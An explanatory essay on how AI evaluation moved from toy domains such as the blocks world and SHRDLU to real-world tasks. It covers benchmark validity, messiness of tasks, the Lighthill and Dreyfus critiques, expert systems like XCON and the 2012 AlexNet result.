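# From toy problems to real-world results in AI, and what the change says about progress

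## What separates a toy task from a real one?

In artificial intelligence (AI) research, a toy domain is a small, fully specified problem that researchers build for study, leaving out most complications of the real setting. The standard example is the blocks world, in which a robot arm, usually simulated, moves blocks on a table one at a time. Around 1970, Terry Winograd's program SHRDLU, developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, stacked blocks in such a world in response to typed English commands. Researchers have worked on toy domains since the early years of the field, and they still disagree about how much success in them implies for ordinary work.

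*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) describes a task near the other end of the range. The researchers instructed an AI system to write a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. Writing the code was the smaller part of the job. The system also had to set up signing certificates, put a privacy policy on a public web page, complete Apple's compliance questionnaires and submit the app to reviewers whom the researchers did not control. The block-stacking task involved nothing similar. The program stored the exact position of every object, no block moved unless the arm moved it, and a wrong move had no consequences.

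### Tests, trials and results

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (Nguyen, 2026) describes benchmarks as proxies. Nobody can test a system on every input it will receive in use, so a sample of tasks has to represent the rest. One of the paper's examples is ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Few people need a program that sorts pictures into ImageNet's categories, but researchers took a high score as evidence that a program could handle images in general.

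A realistic benchmark takes its tasks from real work, or models them on it, but still runs them under test conditions. SWE-bench, for instance, consists of software problems that people reported on GitHub, a website where programmers store and discuss code. El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, approve of it because programmers fix bugs every day, whereas nobody's job is to sort sentences into 19 categories of sentiment, a common academic exercise. In *Good Benchmarks*, Bercovich (2026) uses the making of Terminal Bench, a set of command-line tasks for AI systems, to propose a similar rule: a good task describes a problem that an experienced practitioner would recognise, and its tests check the outcome without prescribing the method.

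Test builders usually give up some control to get realism. *Work Agents* (2026) lists four ways to make work benchmarks: having experts design the tasks, converting real requests, constructing interactive software environments, and starting from professional workspaces. Expert design gives the most control, while starting from professional workspaces gives the most realism.

A field result is an outcome observed where people do the work, with real users, data or consequences, such as Apple's approval of an app. A field trial compares work done with and without a system under ordinary working conditions. For example, a company might give an AI assistant to half of its support staff and count the cases each half resolves. Kapoor and colleagues use "open-world evaluation" to mean a close study of an AI agent on one or a few long, messy, usually real-world tasks.

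An agent is an AI model that acts in steps, using tools such as a web browser and reacting to what they return. The scaffold is the software around the model that gives it tools, instructions and memory. In the app-store task, the model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and the scaffold was OpenClaw, a program that ran on a virtual Mac. A test of an agent measures the model and scaffold together. El Filali and Bedar add that a failure may come from an ambiguous instruction or a broken test set-up rather than a lack of ability. Tests of single operations avoid some of these problems, but *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) argues that they offer little insight into longer workflows.

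Benchmarks with many tasks mostly rely on an automated grader, a program or AI model that scores outputs in place of a human judge. Automated grading suits software tasks because a program can run the repaired code and test whether it works. Prose is harder to grade, and El Filali and Bedar point to ROUGE, which scores a summary by counting the words it shares with a reference text, so a false summary can score well if it uses the right words. An AI model can grade free text, but its biases affect the score.

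Two further terms describe how far a result can be trusted. Construct validity is how well a test measures the ability it is said to measure. External validity is how well a finding holds outside the conditions in which researchers obtained it. Nguyen cites a study in which image classifiers recognised cows far more readily on grass than on a beach. If most cows in a test stand on grass, a high score partly reflects the classifier's ability to recognise grass, so the test has poor construct validity. A different classifier might recognise cows by their shape in clear daylight photographs but fail on dim footage from a barn. A test using the daylight photographs would measure the right ability, but its result would have poor external validity.

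### Six scales of realism

Tasks can be toys to different degrees, and a task can be realistic in one respect and artificial in another. The most detailed account of the differences comes from METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) tested models on software and research tasks, then rated the longer tasks on 16 yes-or-no "messiness" factors, such as whether a mistake is irreversible. The average rated task had 3.2 of the 16 factors, although METR had designed most of the tasks to be realistic.

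Work inside an organisation depends on many facts that nobody writes down, whereas a block-stacking program gets every fact it needs from its designers. Kwa and colleagues roughly measured the effect of this using five real issues in METR's own code. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix them as the people who maintained the code. One fix took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81, and both fixes earned full marks. The sample is small, but the gap is large, and an agent that receives only the problem report is in the contractor's position.

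Real instructions leave out part of what the person wants. Someone who asks for a small, accurate language model may not mention speed, but a model that takes a minute to produce each word fragment is useless. Kwa and colleagues count a task as messier if the agent has to infer such requirements and the scoring checks them. El Filali and Bedar warn about tests that measure guessing instead of inference, because the instructions omit a file path and the grader then looks for the file at that path.

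Toy and real tasks can differ in how they are judged. Code scored every task in METR's main set, and Kwa and colleagues note that this restricts the form of a solution and reduces the need for sensible value judgements. For repairs to METR's own code, they had the maintainers score the work instead, which allowed distinctions that a pass-or-fail test suite cannot make. The maintainers gave 0 to a repair that needed fundamental rework, 0.25 to one that needed minor changes before they could accept it, 0.75 to one with trivial faults, and 1 to one they would accept as it stood.

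**Length.** METR measures a task's length by the time a skilled person needs, which is hard to estimate. Annotators had estimated the repair times in SWE-bench Verified, a selection from SWE-bench. When METR gave contractors four of the repairs labelled "under 15 minutes", the work took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Counting an agent's steps is also unreliable. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) observes that repeated failures can stretch a task of twenty operations to eighty, so a long run may only reflect many errors. The paper therefore calls a task long if the outcome depends on keeping track of earlier steps, or on recovering from trouble, across many interactions.

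**Changes in the setting.** Blocks stay where the arm puts them, and most of METR's test environments also changed only when the agent acted. Ordinary computer systems can change on their own. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) lists server faults, half-loaded pages, unexpected pop-ups and databases whose structure changes during the work. An agent may plan correctly from what was on the screen a minute ago and still act wrongly, and a longer task leaves more time for this to happen. Other people and agents also change the setting as they reply, compete and alter their plans. No task in METR's set involved another autonomous agent.

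**Consequences of an error.** Very few of METR's tasks penalized a single mistake, partly because tasks that did would have made the human comparison runs more expensive. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* gives an example of what such tests leave out. An agent took 98 actions in 22 minutes, and only two had any outside effect. One renamed an account, and the other sent a message to the wrong person. Those two mattered more than the other 96, but an average over all the steps would hide them.

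Five kinds of task differ on these scales roughly as follows.

| Scale | Stacking blocks | Playing an Atari video game | Classifying an image | Repairing a real software issue under test | Paid freelance project |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | All in the program's memory | Nearly all on the screen | All in the image | Problem report and code, without the maintainers' background knowledge | Brief and files; the rest comes from asking the client |
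| Goal | An exact arrangement | The highest score | One label from a fixed list | A working repair, which tests unseen by the agent define | A result that suits the client, whose wishes are partly unstated |
| Judge | A check of the final arrangement | The game's own counter | Comparison with a stored label | Automated tests | The client |
| Length | A few moves | Minutes of play | One step | Minutes to hours for an engineer | Hours to weeks for a professional |
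| Changes in the setting | None, except by the arm | Constant, under fixed rules | None | Almost none | The client replies and may revise the brief |
| Cost of an error | A restart | A lost life, then a restart | One lost mark | A failed test | A lost fee or client, or damage to the client's business |

A task can be realistic in one column and artificial in another, so the columns do not give a single ranking. A photograph comes from the real world but never changes, while an Atari game is a closed program that changes all the time. Software repair benchmarks use real code, but automated tests judge the fixes, and a bad fix has no consequences. The Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of freelance projects, uses human judges but has no client to answer questions.

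### Realism of the study

Kapoor and colleagues classify evaluations where the scales above classify tasks. They use five dimensions and let the overall pattern decide:

- Openness: whether the evaluation takes place among live users, services or platforms, or in a sandbox, a sealed-off computer environment.
- Complexity and duration: whether the task requires days or weeks of human effort over many interdependent steps, or only minutes or hours.
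- Number of tasks: whether there are few enough tasks for people to inspect each one closely.
- Human intervention: whether people may step in when the agent meets an obstacle that has nothing to do with the ability under test, such as a puzzle that a website uses to keep out automated programs.
- Method of evaluation: whether the evaluators mainly read the record of what the agent did, or rely on one average over many runs.

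Both schemes include duration. Openness covers much of two of the six scales, since a live platform changes by itself and errors there have serious consequences. No dimension directly covers missing facts or unstated goals, though they tend to come with live settings. The number of tasks and the rule on human help describe how researchers conduct a study, and both can vary while the task stays the same.

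This is why an open-world evaluation can use a toy domain. In Claude Plays Pokemon, Anthropic's model played a children's video game, a closed world with fixed rules. Kapoor and colleagues still count it as an open-world evaluation because it was one very long task and people assessed it by looking at how the model played. Changing the grader can also change a task's category. GDPval, OpenAI's set of professional tasks, resembles an open-world evaluation when expert reviewers grade the work, as OpenAI intended. A common variant uses an AI grader, which makes the tasks work much like an ordinary benchmark that records only outcomes.

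### Realism and difficulty

Go is a toy domain in the sense used here, but it is very hard. Both players see the whole board, the rules fit on a page, and the player with more points wins. Müller (2017), in *Computer Go*, describes the game as having simple rules and complex strategy. Computers remained weaker than the best humans until 2016, when DeepMind's program AlphaGo defeated the champion Lee Sedol. According to the Computer History Museum's *AI and Play, Part 2*, Go had seemed the last bastion of human creativity and strategic thinking. Even the blocks world can be hard. Finding the shortest sequence of moves is an NP-hard problem, which means that nobody knows a method that stays fast on every case as the number of blocks grows.

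The reverse case, a real task with trivial content, is common in offices. *Harder Than the Task* (Barres, Barton and colleagues, 2026) describes an employee who must determine the official start dates of a group of staff after a merger. The calculation is simple, but the information is spread across a handbook, a merger agreement and what several people know, and some of it is contradictory or confidential. The paper calls this organisational difficulty: the worker has to find, obtain or reconcile the inputs, or get the authority to act. Technical difficulty is what remains once someone has supplied all of these, as with a complex engineering problem that comes with a complete specification. A task can have either kind without the other, or both, as in the design of a clinical trial.

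Barres and colleagues then labelled 522 prominent benchmarks and found that 118 of them (23%) were described as including at least one of six organisational conditions. Where authority was included, it was mostly as a written policy, and work with colleagues was almost absent. Benchmark descriptions are an imperfect guide to what the tasks contain, but the count suggests that benchmark builders have mostly made tests harder technically. A record score on a technically harder test is no evidence of how well a system handles organisational conditions.

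*Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) tests, among other things, whether agents report misconduct and resist unsafe pressure. It also allows a small comparison between realistic and benchmark material, because about two fifths of its tasks come from real-world records, such as accident reports, and the rest from existing benchmarks and datasets. The tasks from benchmarks and datasets were harder by 10.4 points on average, but the 24 entries ranked in almost the same order on both groups, with a correlation of 0.99. All the tasks ran under test conditions, so the comparison covers only where tasks come from and doesn't show how the same models would rank in the field.

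Kwa and colleagues deliberately made one task messier. The task was to find a fact in a collection of documents, and they gave the files and folders meaningless names and removed the report's name from the question. People then needed 53 minutes instead of 24, but the success rate of OpenAI's o1 rose from 34% to 50%. The original question referred to the "AR report", while the file used the name "ARA report", so o1 often searched for the exact words, found nothing and guessed. Without the name, it searched more widely. This is only one task, but it shows that the same complication can slow people down and help a model.

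Over the whole METR set, success was lower on messier tasks, but it rose over time at a similar rate on messy and tidy ones. That is some evidence that progress had not been confined to tidy problems, though it is limited because even the messier tasks had automatic scoring and few lasting consequences. The messiness factors were also chosen partly because they seemed likely to trouble the models of the day. Human working time has a similar weakness as a measure of difficulty. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, notes that some spatial reasoning problems take a person moments but an AI fails at them, while other tasks would take a person extremely long and an AI very little time.

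### What toy problems are for

Researchers simplify a problem so they can change one thing and hold the rest constant. The experiment with renamed files depended on this. If it had taken place in a working office, the documents, questions and network would all have varied between runs, and nobody could have traced the change in o1's success to the wording of the question. Barres and colleagues, who want more organisational conditions in benchmarks, concede that holding those conditions constant can be essential for identifying technical ability. A closed domain can also make a method easier to understand. The Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Eric Jang*, about rebuilding AlphaGo, presents AlphaGo as the cleanest worked example of search, learning from experience and self-play, in which a program improves by playing against itself.

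Small problems are also easy to repeat. A simulated arm can stack blocks thousands of times in an afternoon. An Anthropic experiment in which agents wrote a C compiler, a program that translates C code into machine instructions, cost about $20,000, and few groups could afford to run it a hundred times. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their own method, open-world evaluation, cannot cleanly rank models because, with so few runs, chance variation between runs can exceed the difference between two agents. Such evaluations can show that an agent is able to do something, but not how often it would succeed.

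Comparison also requires everyone to face the same task. A benchmark gives separate research groups a shared target, and Kapoor and colleagues cite the statistician David Donoho's view that this was the "secret sauce" of the field's practical success over half a century. Live settings change over time. An agent with internet access may find a published solution that did not exist a year earlier, so its result can't be compared with one from before the solution appeared.

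Nguyen credits much of the field's speed to precise scores, which let engineers keep the techniques that raise the score and discard the others. Kapoor and colleagues warn that developers can optimise for any task precise enough to be a benchmark, and so raise the score without improving the ability the benchmark is supposed to measure. On multiple-choice medical questions, for example, a model scores higher if it always guesses when it does not know the answer, but a doctor who relied on it for advice would be worse off for the guessing.

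## Why did early successes in toy worlds fail to carry over?

SHRDLU, Winograd's block-stacking program, answered questions and carried out commands about a small scene of blocks, pyramids and a box on a display screen. Winograd wrote it to study language, and he chose the blocks mainly because they gave the program something to talk about. His thesis, *Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program* (Winograd, 1971), starts from the failure of machine translation, which a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences had judged a failure in 1966. Winograd blamed programs that contained a grammar but no knowledge of the subject. In one of his examples, city councilmen refuse some women a permit for a demonstration. If the reason is that "they feared violence", "they" means the councilmen, but if it is that "they advocated revolution", "they" means the women. A translator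 into French has to choose between masculine and feminine forms of "they", and grammar alone doesn't settle the choice. Winograd's remedy was to give a program thorough knowledge of one very small subject.

### How SHRDLU worked

A parser worked out the grammatical structure of each sentence. Semantic routines turned the structure into a request about particular objects, and a reasoning system called PLANNER, designed by Carl Hewitt, found the answer or made a plan. The semantic routines checked whether each phrase made sense as soon as the parser had it, and they could use PLANNER to check it against the scene.

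The scene was a list of facts giving each object's size, shape, colour and position, and what it rested on. Winograd assumed that a robot eye had already supplied these facts, so they were all in memory at the start. When an object moved, small programs deleted the facts that were no longer true and added the new ones.

The conversation in the thesis opens with a request to pick up a big red block. The semantic routines turned the noun phrase into a search for an object that was a block, red and big, and PLANNER found one with a green block on top of it. The grasping procedure required an empty hand and a clear top, so PLANNER created a subgoal of removing the green block. That required a free space, which another routine calculated from the sizes and positions of everything on the table. The simulated arm moved only when the whole plan was ready. If a later step had failed, PLANNER would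 have gone back and tried another place for the green block.

The user then asked for "the pyramid". The scene contained three pyramids and nobody had mentioned any of them, so the program replied that it did not know which one the user meant. The user next asked the program to find a block taller than the one in the hand and put "it" into the box. The program looked up what the hand was holding, compared heights, reported which block it took "it" to mean, put down the red block and moved a taller blue one.

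SHRDLU also stored its larger goals and the reason for each. When the user asked why it had cleared off a small red cube, the program could answer from this record that it did so to put the cube on a green one. If the user kept asking why, the answers eventually reached the user's request for a stack.

Much of this depended on the closed world. The command "put the blue pyramid on the block in the box" has two grammatical readings, and the program rejected one because no blue pyramid was on a block. This inference is safe only if the program's list of objects is complete. When the user claimed there had been five blocks to the left of the box, the program replied that there had been four. It could reconstruct the earlier scene because it had recorded every movement and nothing else could move a block.

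The physics was simplified too. An object rested on whatever lay directly below its centre of gravity, so a block bridging a gap between two others counted as unsupported. Winograd called this an extreme simplification and wrote that a real robot would need a much more general idea of support. The grammar depended less on the blocks, and he reported that the language programs had already been adapted to other uses. But in a 1991 interview he said he had worked through the famous conversation line by line, and nobody had tried to make a program that other people could use.

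### The case for micro-worlds

Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, who ran research at the laboratory where Winograd worked, defended small worlds as a method. In *Progress Report on Artificial Intelligence* (Minsky and Papert, 1971), they call such a model a "micro-world" and admit that almost every statement about it would be false of the real world. They compare it to an engineer's model of a machine, which may treat the parts as perfectly rigid and frictionless and give an absurd answer, such as infinite resistance to disturbance at one frequency. The answer is still useful because it suggests that the real machine has a resonance near that frequency. The engineer then studies that region with a second model that includes damping.

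Minsky and Papert planned to build many micro-worlds and join them into larger systems. They also argued that a young science learns most by understanding a few problems thoroughly. Both arguments are reasonable, but the engineer in their example knows how the frictionless model is wrong and which model to try next. SHRDLU lacked this kind of knowledge. It did not represent the difference between its model of support and real support, so it could not detect when the model no longer applied. Minsky and Papert recognised that programs would need such knowledge, and regarded using simplified models without being misled by them as a central problem for AI.

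### Combinatorial growth

The number of possible situations grows much faster than the number of objects. Suppose each block has its own label, and only the make-up of the towers matters, not where they stand. Three blocks can form one tower in 6 orders, or a tower of two beside a single block in 6 ways, or three separate blocks in 1 way, which makes 13 arrangements. For *n* blocks the number is

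Σ (from *k* = 1 to *n*) C(*n* − 1, *k* − 1) × *n*! / *k*!

where *k* is the number of towers. To see why, put the blocks in a line, which can be done in *n*! ways, and cut the line at *k* − 1 of its *n* − 1 gaps. Dividing by *k*! removes the order of the towers, which does not matter.

| Blocks | Arrangements | Time to visit them all at a million a second |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13 | Far less than a second |
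| 5 | 501 | Less than a thousandth of a second |
| 10 | 58,941,091 | About a minute |
| 15 | 65,573,803,186,921 | About two years |
| 20 | About 3.3 × 10²⁰ | About ten million years |

A blind search tries moves with no guide to which ones lead towards the goal, so it may have to visit a large share of the possible arrangements of the blocks. Faster hardware helps only a little, since a computer a thousand times faster would still need about ten thousand years for twenty blocks.

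People can easily solve block-stacking problems by putting every block on the table and then building the towers from the bottom up. No block moves more than twice, so ten blocks need at most 20 moves. The plan may not be the shortest, but it always works if the table is large enough. SHRDLU's procedures for clearing and stacking contained similar knowledge, which kept its search manageable. That knowledge is useless for drawing up a timetable or diagnosing a fever, and a program without comparable knowledge of those tasks has to use something closer to blind search.

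Minsky and Papert described this pattern in programs that proved theorems from a set of stated facts. The programs did a presentable job when the problem was simple and the facts were few, but they ground to "an exponential stop" as researchers relaxed these restrictions. A demonstration with few objects doesn't reveal this slowdown, because almost any method is fast enough on a small problem.

### Missing background knowledge

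Ordinary tasks also require facts that nobody thinks to state. According to Minsky and Papert, the common-sense knowledge needed to get to the airport or change a tyre would fill a small book, and each new kind of problem would need another. They thought any six-year-old understood owning, giving, breaking and preventing better than any program of the day. SHRDLU did not need these ideas because the blocks in its world had no owners and could not break.

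More facts are also harder to keep up to date. In 1969 John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described the frame problem. If a program reasons in formal logic, a rule that an action moves block A does not imply that block B keeps its colour. The programmer has to state that too, along with every other fact the action leaves unchanged. With 20 kinds of action and 100 kinds of fact, that could mean nearly 2,000 such statements.

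SHRDLU avoided the problem by changing only the facts that a movement affected. This was reliable because the arm could only move, grasp and let go, and Winograd had worked out every effect in advance. The same method is not reliable for a robot carrying a tray through an office, where the cups move with the tray, the coffee may spill, and someone may meanwhile shut the door.

Logicians later found compact ways to state that a fact persists unless something changes it, but that leaves the wider difficulty of deciding which facts matter. The philosopher Daniel Dennett illustrated this difficulty in *Cognitive Wheels* (1984) with a story about robots. The first robot has to rescue its spare battery from a room with a time bomb. It pulls out the wagon holding the battery, but the bomb is on the wagon too. Its designers build a second robot that works out the consequences of each action. The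 bomb explodes just after this robot proves that moving the wagon will not change the colour of the walls. A third robot is still listing irrelevant consequences to ignore when the bomb explodes.

The most ambitious attempt to supply the missing knowledge by hand was Cyc, which Douglas Lenat began in 1984. Over several decades his staff entered millions of facts and rules. Cyc had some commercial uses, but it never became able to read ordinary text and teach itself the rest, as Lenat had hoped. The failure is evidence that the gap was much larger than it seemed in 1971, though it doesn't prove that hand-written knowledge can never be enough.

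### Work the researcher had already done

In 1957, Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon began the General Problem Solver, a program whose method was meant to suit many kinds of problem. It compared the present state with the goal, picked a difference, and looked for an action that would reduce it. If it could not take that action yet, it made meeting the conditions for the action a new goal. The method solved puzzles such as the Towers of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another without putting a larger disc on a smaller one.

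But the user first had to describe the possible states, the legal moves and the relevant differences. For the Towers of Hanoi this takes a few lines, since only the positions of the discs matter. For a practical problem, such as why a factory keeps missing its deliveries, finding the right description may be most of the work. Solving a problem that a user has already described is not evidence that a program could produce the description itself.

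Learning programs had similar help. Minsky and Papert describe a program by Patrick Winston that learned what an arch is from four examples. The teacher showed it an arch, then two similar structures that were not arches. In one the upright blocks touched, and in the other they did not support the top. The last example was an arch with a wedge on top instead of a brick. From these the program defined an arch as a prism supported by two upright blocks that do not touch.

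The program needed only four examples, but Winston had given it the relations "supports" and "touches" and the category "prism", and the teacher had chosen examples that each made one difference stand out. Minsky and Papert acknowledged that examples in the wrong order could mislead the program irreparably, and that other subjects might need other priorities. The program did learn something from the examples, but it did so by choosing among a few ideas that a person had already found to be the right ones. Someone would have to find the right ideas again for chairs or faces.

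### The Lighthill report

In Britain, these problems raised questions about public funding. The Science Research Council, which funded most university research, asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge applied mathematician from outside the field, for his opinion of AI. He spent two months on his survey, which the council published with replies as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973).

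Lighthill found respectable but modest results in practical automation and in computer models of the brain. He was much harsher about the work that was supposed to connect them, which he called "building robots". This work included programs for chess and table-top worlds. He blamed a general failure to recognise the combinatorial explosion. He wrote that such programs were effective "when and only when" they contained substantial human knowledge about the particular problem. He admired Winograd's thesis, but a large computer had been barely sufficient for its program to converse slowly about a table top, and he expected combinatorial growth to defeat any extension to a much wider subject.

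Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex, answered in the same volume that the work Lighthill condemned was basic research with its own aim of finding out what mechanisms could produce intelligent behaviour. John McCarthy, then at Stanford, took a similar line in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, pointing out that researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning and that "heuristic" usually meant a device for reducing it. McCarthy also thought that Lighthill, who was disappointed that programs needed detailed knowledge, had overlooked how hard it is to represent such knowledge in a program at all.

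Lighthill and McCarthy also disagreed about aircraft. Lighthill had praised an automatic landing system, built with conventional engineering, that landed more reliably than human pilots. McCarthy replied that radio signals gave the aircraft its exact position relative to a straight runway that was guaranteed to be clear. He said that landing on an unprepared dirt strip, with potholes and perhaps cows, would need AI. His reply also shows that an automatic system can succeed in real use when people make the setting as tidy as the system requires.

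In his reply to Lighthill, McCarthy conceded that many papers announced that a computer had done something for the first time but never explained how the program worked. He also traced some failed forecasts to overconfidence in general schemes, including the General Problem Solver and PLANNER, the reasoning system inside SHRDLU. The replies to Lighthill are convincing on the purpose of the research, but they do not answer his observation that general methods had not carried over from small problems to large ones. According to the history published with Lighthill's report, British academic confidence in AI collapsed and took almost a decade to recover.

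### Dreyfus and the first step

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had made a more general objection in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965) and again in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). He argued that researchers treated each small success as progress towards human-level intelligence, and so assumed that a continuous path led from one to the other. A man who climbs a tree is closer to the moon, but climbing taller trees will never get him there. Dreyfus later called this error the first-step fallacy, a name he took from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel.

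Success on a small problem does not by itself imply success on a large one, but some early successes do lead to larger ones. The Wright brothers' longest flight in December 1903 lasted 59 seconds. In October 1905 they flew for more than half an hour in an improved aircraft that used the same basic method of control. A tree climber can get no higher than the top of the tree, whereas nothing in the Wrights' method limited a flight to one minute. To decide which case a new result resembles, one needs to know what limits the method and how its performance changes as the problem grows.

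Both kinds of evidence counted against SHRDLU. Programmers had to write new procedures by hand for every new subject, and a larger world meant far more combinations to consider. Dreyfus was right about programs like this, but for reasons that applied only to them.

Pessimists can also extrapolate without support, as Minsky and Papert did in the same report that defended micro-worlds. They discussed perceptrons, simple learning programs that adjust numerical weights slightly after each example. They suspected that no procedure of this kind could train versions with several layers, though they admitted they could not prove it. In the 1980s researchers trained multi-layer networks by making many small adjustments to the weights, and today's image and language systems are based on that method. Lighthill made a similar mistake when he wrote that recognising handwritten characters seemed completely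 out of reach. By the late 1990s banks were using programs to read handwritten amounts on cheques.

### Brooks and robots in the real world

The MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks thought that researchers should stop using simplified worlds. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990) and *Intelligence without Representation* (1991), he argued that deciding what to leave out of a description is the hard part of intelligence, and that researchers had been doing it for their programs. A typical program might be told that a person can sit or stand on a chair. It could then easily work out how someone might reach a bunch of bananas, but it could not recognise a chair in a cluttered room.

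Brooks also pointed out that animals took far longer to evolve reliable sight and movement than humans then took to develop language and expert reasoning, which suggested to him that sight and movement were the harder part. He therefore proposed to build complete robots that did something simple in ordinary rooms, and to add abilities in layers. The lowest layer kept the robot from hitting things, the next made it wander, and another sent it towards places it could see. The robots kept no central map, because they could look at the world again whenever they needed to. One of them, Herbert, collected empty drink cans from the laboratory's offices.

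This approach prevents one kind of self-deception, because a robot in an office can't rely on a convenient description of its surroundings, but it leaves Dreyfus's question open. In *Today the Earwig, Tomorrow Man?* (1991), the philosopher David Kirsh objected that much of human thought requires concepts, and that adding layers of reflexes might never produce them. In 1990 Brooks helped found the company that became iRobot, which has sold millions of Roomba vacuum cleaners. The Roomba works in real homes, but we can infer little from its success about whether the approach could lead to language or long-term planning.

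### XCON and the expert systems

Lighthill had singled out DENDRAL as an excellent example of practical success. The program inferred the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements, and he credited its results to the detailed chemistry its developers had built into it. Researchers came to call such programs expert systems and usually wrote them as long lists of if-then rules taken from interviews with specialists.

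The best-known commercial example was XCON, which John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University developed for Digital Equipment Corporation. Digital sold its VAX computers as separate parts, and a customer could receive a disk drive without its cable. XCON checked each order, added missing parts and worked out where every component should go. It needed little search, because its rules nearly always determined the next step. Digital began using it in 1980, and by 1986 it had processed about 80,000 orders, with a reported accuracy of 95 to 98 per cent. Estimates of the savings range from about $25 million to $40 million a year. They are rough, since the higher figure came from Digital's own staff and nobody compared similar factories with and without the program.

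XCON also needed constant maintenance. In a 1987 paper, Elliot Soloway, Judy Bachant and Keith Jensen reported that it had grown to 6,200 rules and that about half of them changed every year, or roughly 60 a week. New products made old rules wrong, and changing one rule could affect others in ways that were hard to predict. Digital eventually developed a stricter method for writing the rules because the program was becoming too difficult to change.

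XCON succeeded commercially, but its task had several features of a toy domain. Digital's catalogue listed all the parts, its engineers decided which combinations were valid, and staff could correct a mistake before the computer reached the customer. The program paid for itself because Digital had so many similar orders. Its rules about cabinets and cables were useless for other problems, and it did not learn from the orders it processed. Many companies built their own expert systems in the 1980s, and many later abandoned them, often because keeping the rules current cost too much. Programmers could reuse the software that applied the rules, but a company that wanted a program to assess insurance claims still had to start by interviewing its own experts.

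## Did image recognition in 2012 mark the turning point?

Unlike an expert system, a learning program works out its own rules from examples. The result people cite most often in favour of this approach is from 2012, when a neural network won a photograph-recognition contest by a wide margin. Within two years, nearly every other entrant had adopted the same method.

### The contest

The ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge began in 2010. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, describe how the organisers built it. The organisers searched Flickr and other websites for pictures in 1,000 categories, including 120 dog breeds. They also searched in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian to get more variety. Workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, then voted on whether each picture matched its category.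 In 2012 the entrants received about 1.2 million labelled photographs for training, and their programs had to label 100,000 others whose labels the organisers kept secret. PASCAL VOC, the older contest that the organisers used as their model, had 20 categories and about 20,000 pictures.

Each picture had a single official label, even if it showed several things. A photograph of a strawberry and an apple might have the label "strawberry", with nothing in the picture to indicate which fruit the organisers had chosen. The rules therefore allowed five guesses per picture. The top-five error is the share of pictures for which none of the five guesses matches the label. Random guessing would give an error of 99.5%.

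### How AlexNet worked

Researchers now call the winning network AlexNet, after Alex Krizhevsky, who built it at the University of Toronto with Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton. A neural network consists of layers of simple units joined by adjustable numerical weights. AlexNet has eight layers and 60 million weights (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012, *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*).

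AlexNet's first five layers were convolutional. A convolutional layer applies small grids of weights, called filters, at every position in the picture, and each filter gives a high output wherever the picture matches its pattern. The first layer had 96 filters, each covering 11 by 11 pixels. Later layers applied filters to the outputs of earlier ones, so they could detect larger and more complicated patterns. Because a filter uses the same weights everywhere, it can detect an edge in any part of the picture, and the network needs far fewer weights than if it had separate weights for each position. The last three layers combined all the outputs into a probability for each of the 1,000 categories.

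The filters came from training, and nobody designed them. The weights started as random numbers. Backpropagation, a method from the 1980s, calculated how a change in each weight would affect the error, and the training program then adjusted every weight slightly to reduce the error. It repeated this for about 90 passes through the photographs. By the end, many of the first-layer filters detected edges at a particular angle, and others detected blobs of colour.

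Training took five to six days on two graphics processors, chips that were developed for video games and do many simple calculations at once. Each had only 3 gigabytes of memory, too little for the whole network, so Krizhevsky put half of the filters on each and let the two exchange results only at certain layers. A network with 60 million weights can memorise its training pictures without learning to recognise new ones. To prevent this, the team trained it on random crops and mirror images of the photographs, and switched off a random half of the units in two of the layers at each step.

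A single AlexNet had a top-five error of 18.2%. Averaging the predictions of five networks lowered the error to 16.4%, and adding two more that had trained on a larger set of ImageNet pictures lowered it to 15.3%. The runner-up, from the University of Tokyo, had an error of 26.2%. Averaging and extra pictures therefore account for part of the gap that is usually quoted, between 15.3% and 26.2%. But the runner-up had also averaged several classifiers, and a single AlexNet still beat it by eight percentage points.

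### Why researchers took the result seriously

Neural networks had already done well on tidy images. On MNIST, a collection of small handwritten digits, the lowest error rate was below 0.3%, which is close to human performance. The ImageNet photographs were much more varied. People had taken them for their own purposes, and they showed objects at many sizes and angles and against many backgrounds.

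The margin was also unusually large. The 2010 winner had an error of 28.2%, and the best entry by the older methods two years later was only two points better. Those methods described edges, textures and colours with formulas that researchers had designed by hand, called features, and used learning mainly in the last step. The Toronto team recalled in the preface to a later reprint of *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* that a leading conference had rejected a paper by Yann LeCun, a pioneer of convolutional networks, on the grounds that a neural network gave no insight into how to design a vision system.

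The network's lead over other methods grew with the size of the problem, and this matters more for judging progress. Micro-world programs had slowed to a halt when researchers added more objects. Krizhevsky's team tested a slightly deeper version of their network on 10,184 categories instead of 1,000. Its top-five error was 40.9%, against 17.0% for the original network on the 2010 contest pictures, so the larger problem was harder. But the best published result by another method was 60.9%, which gave the network a lead of 20 points, up from about 9 on the 2010 pictures. More data also helped. A network trained on all 15 million ImageNet pictures, and then on the contest's own, had an error of 16.6% instead of 18.2%, though it also had one more layer.

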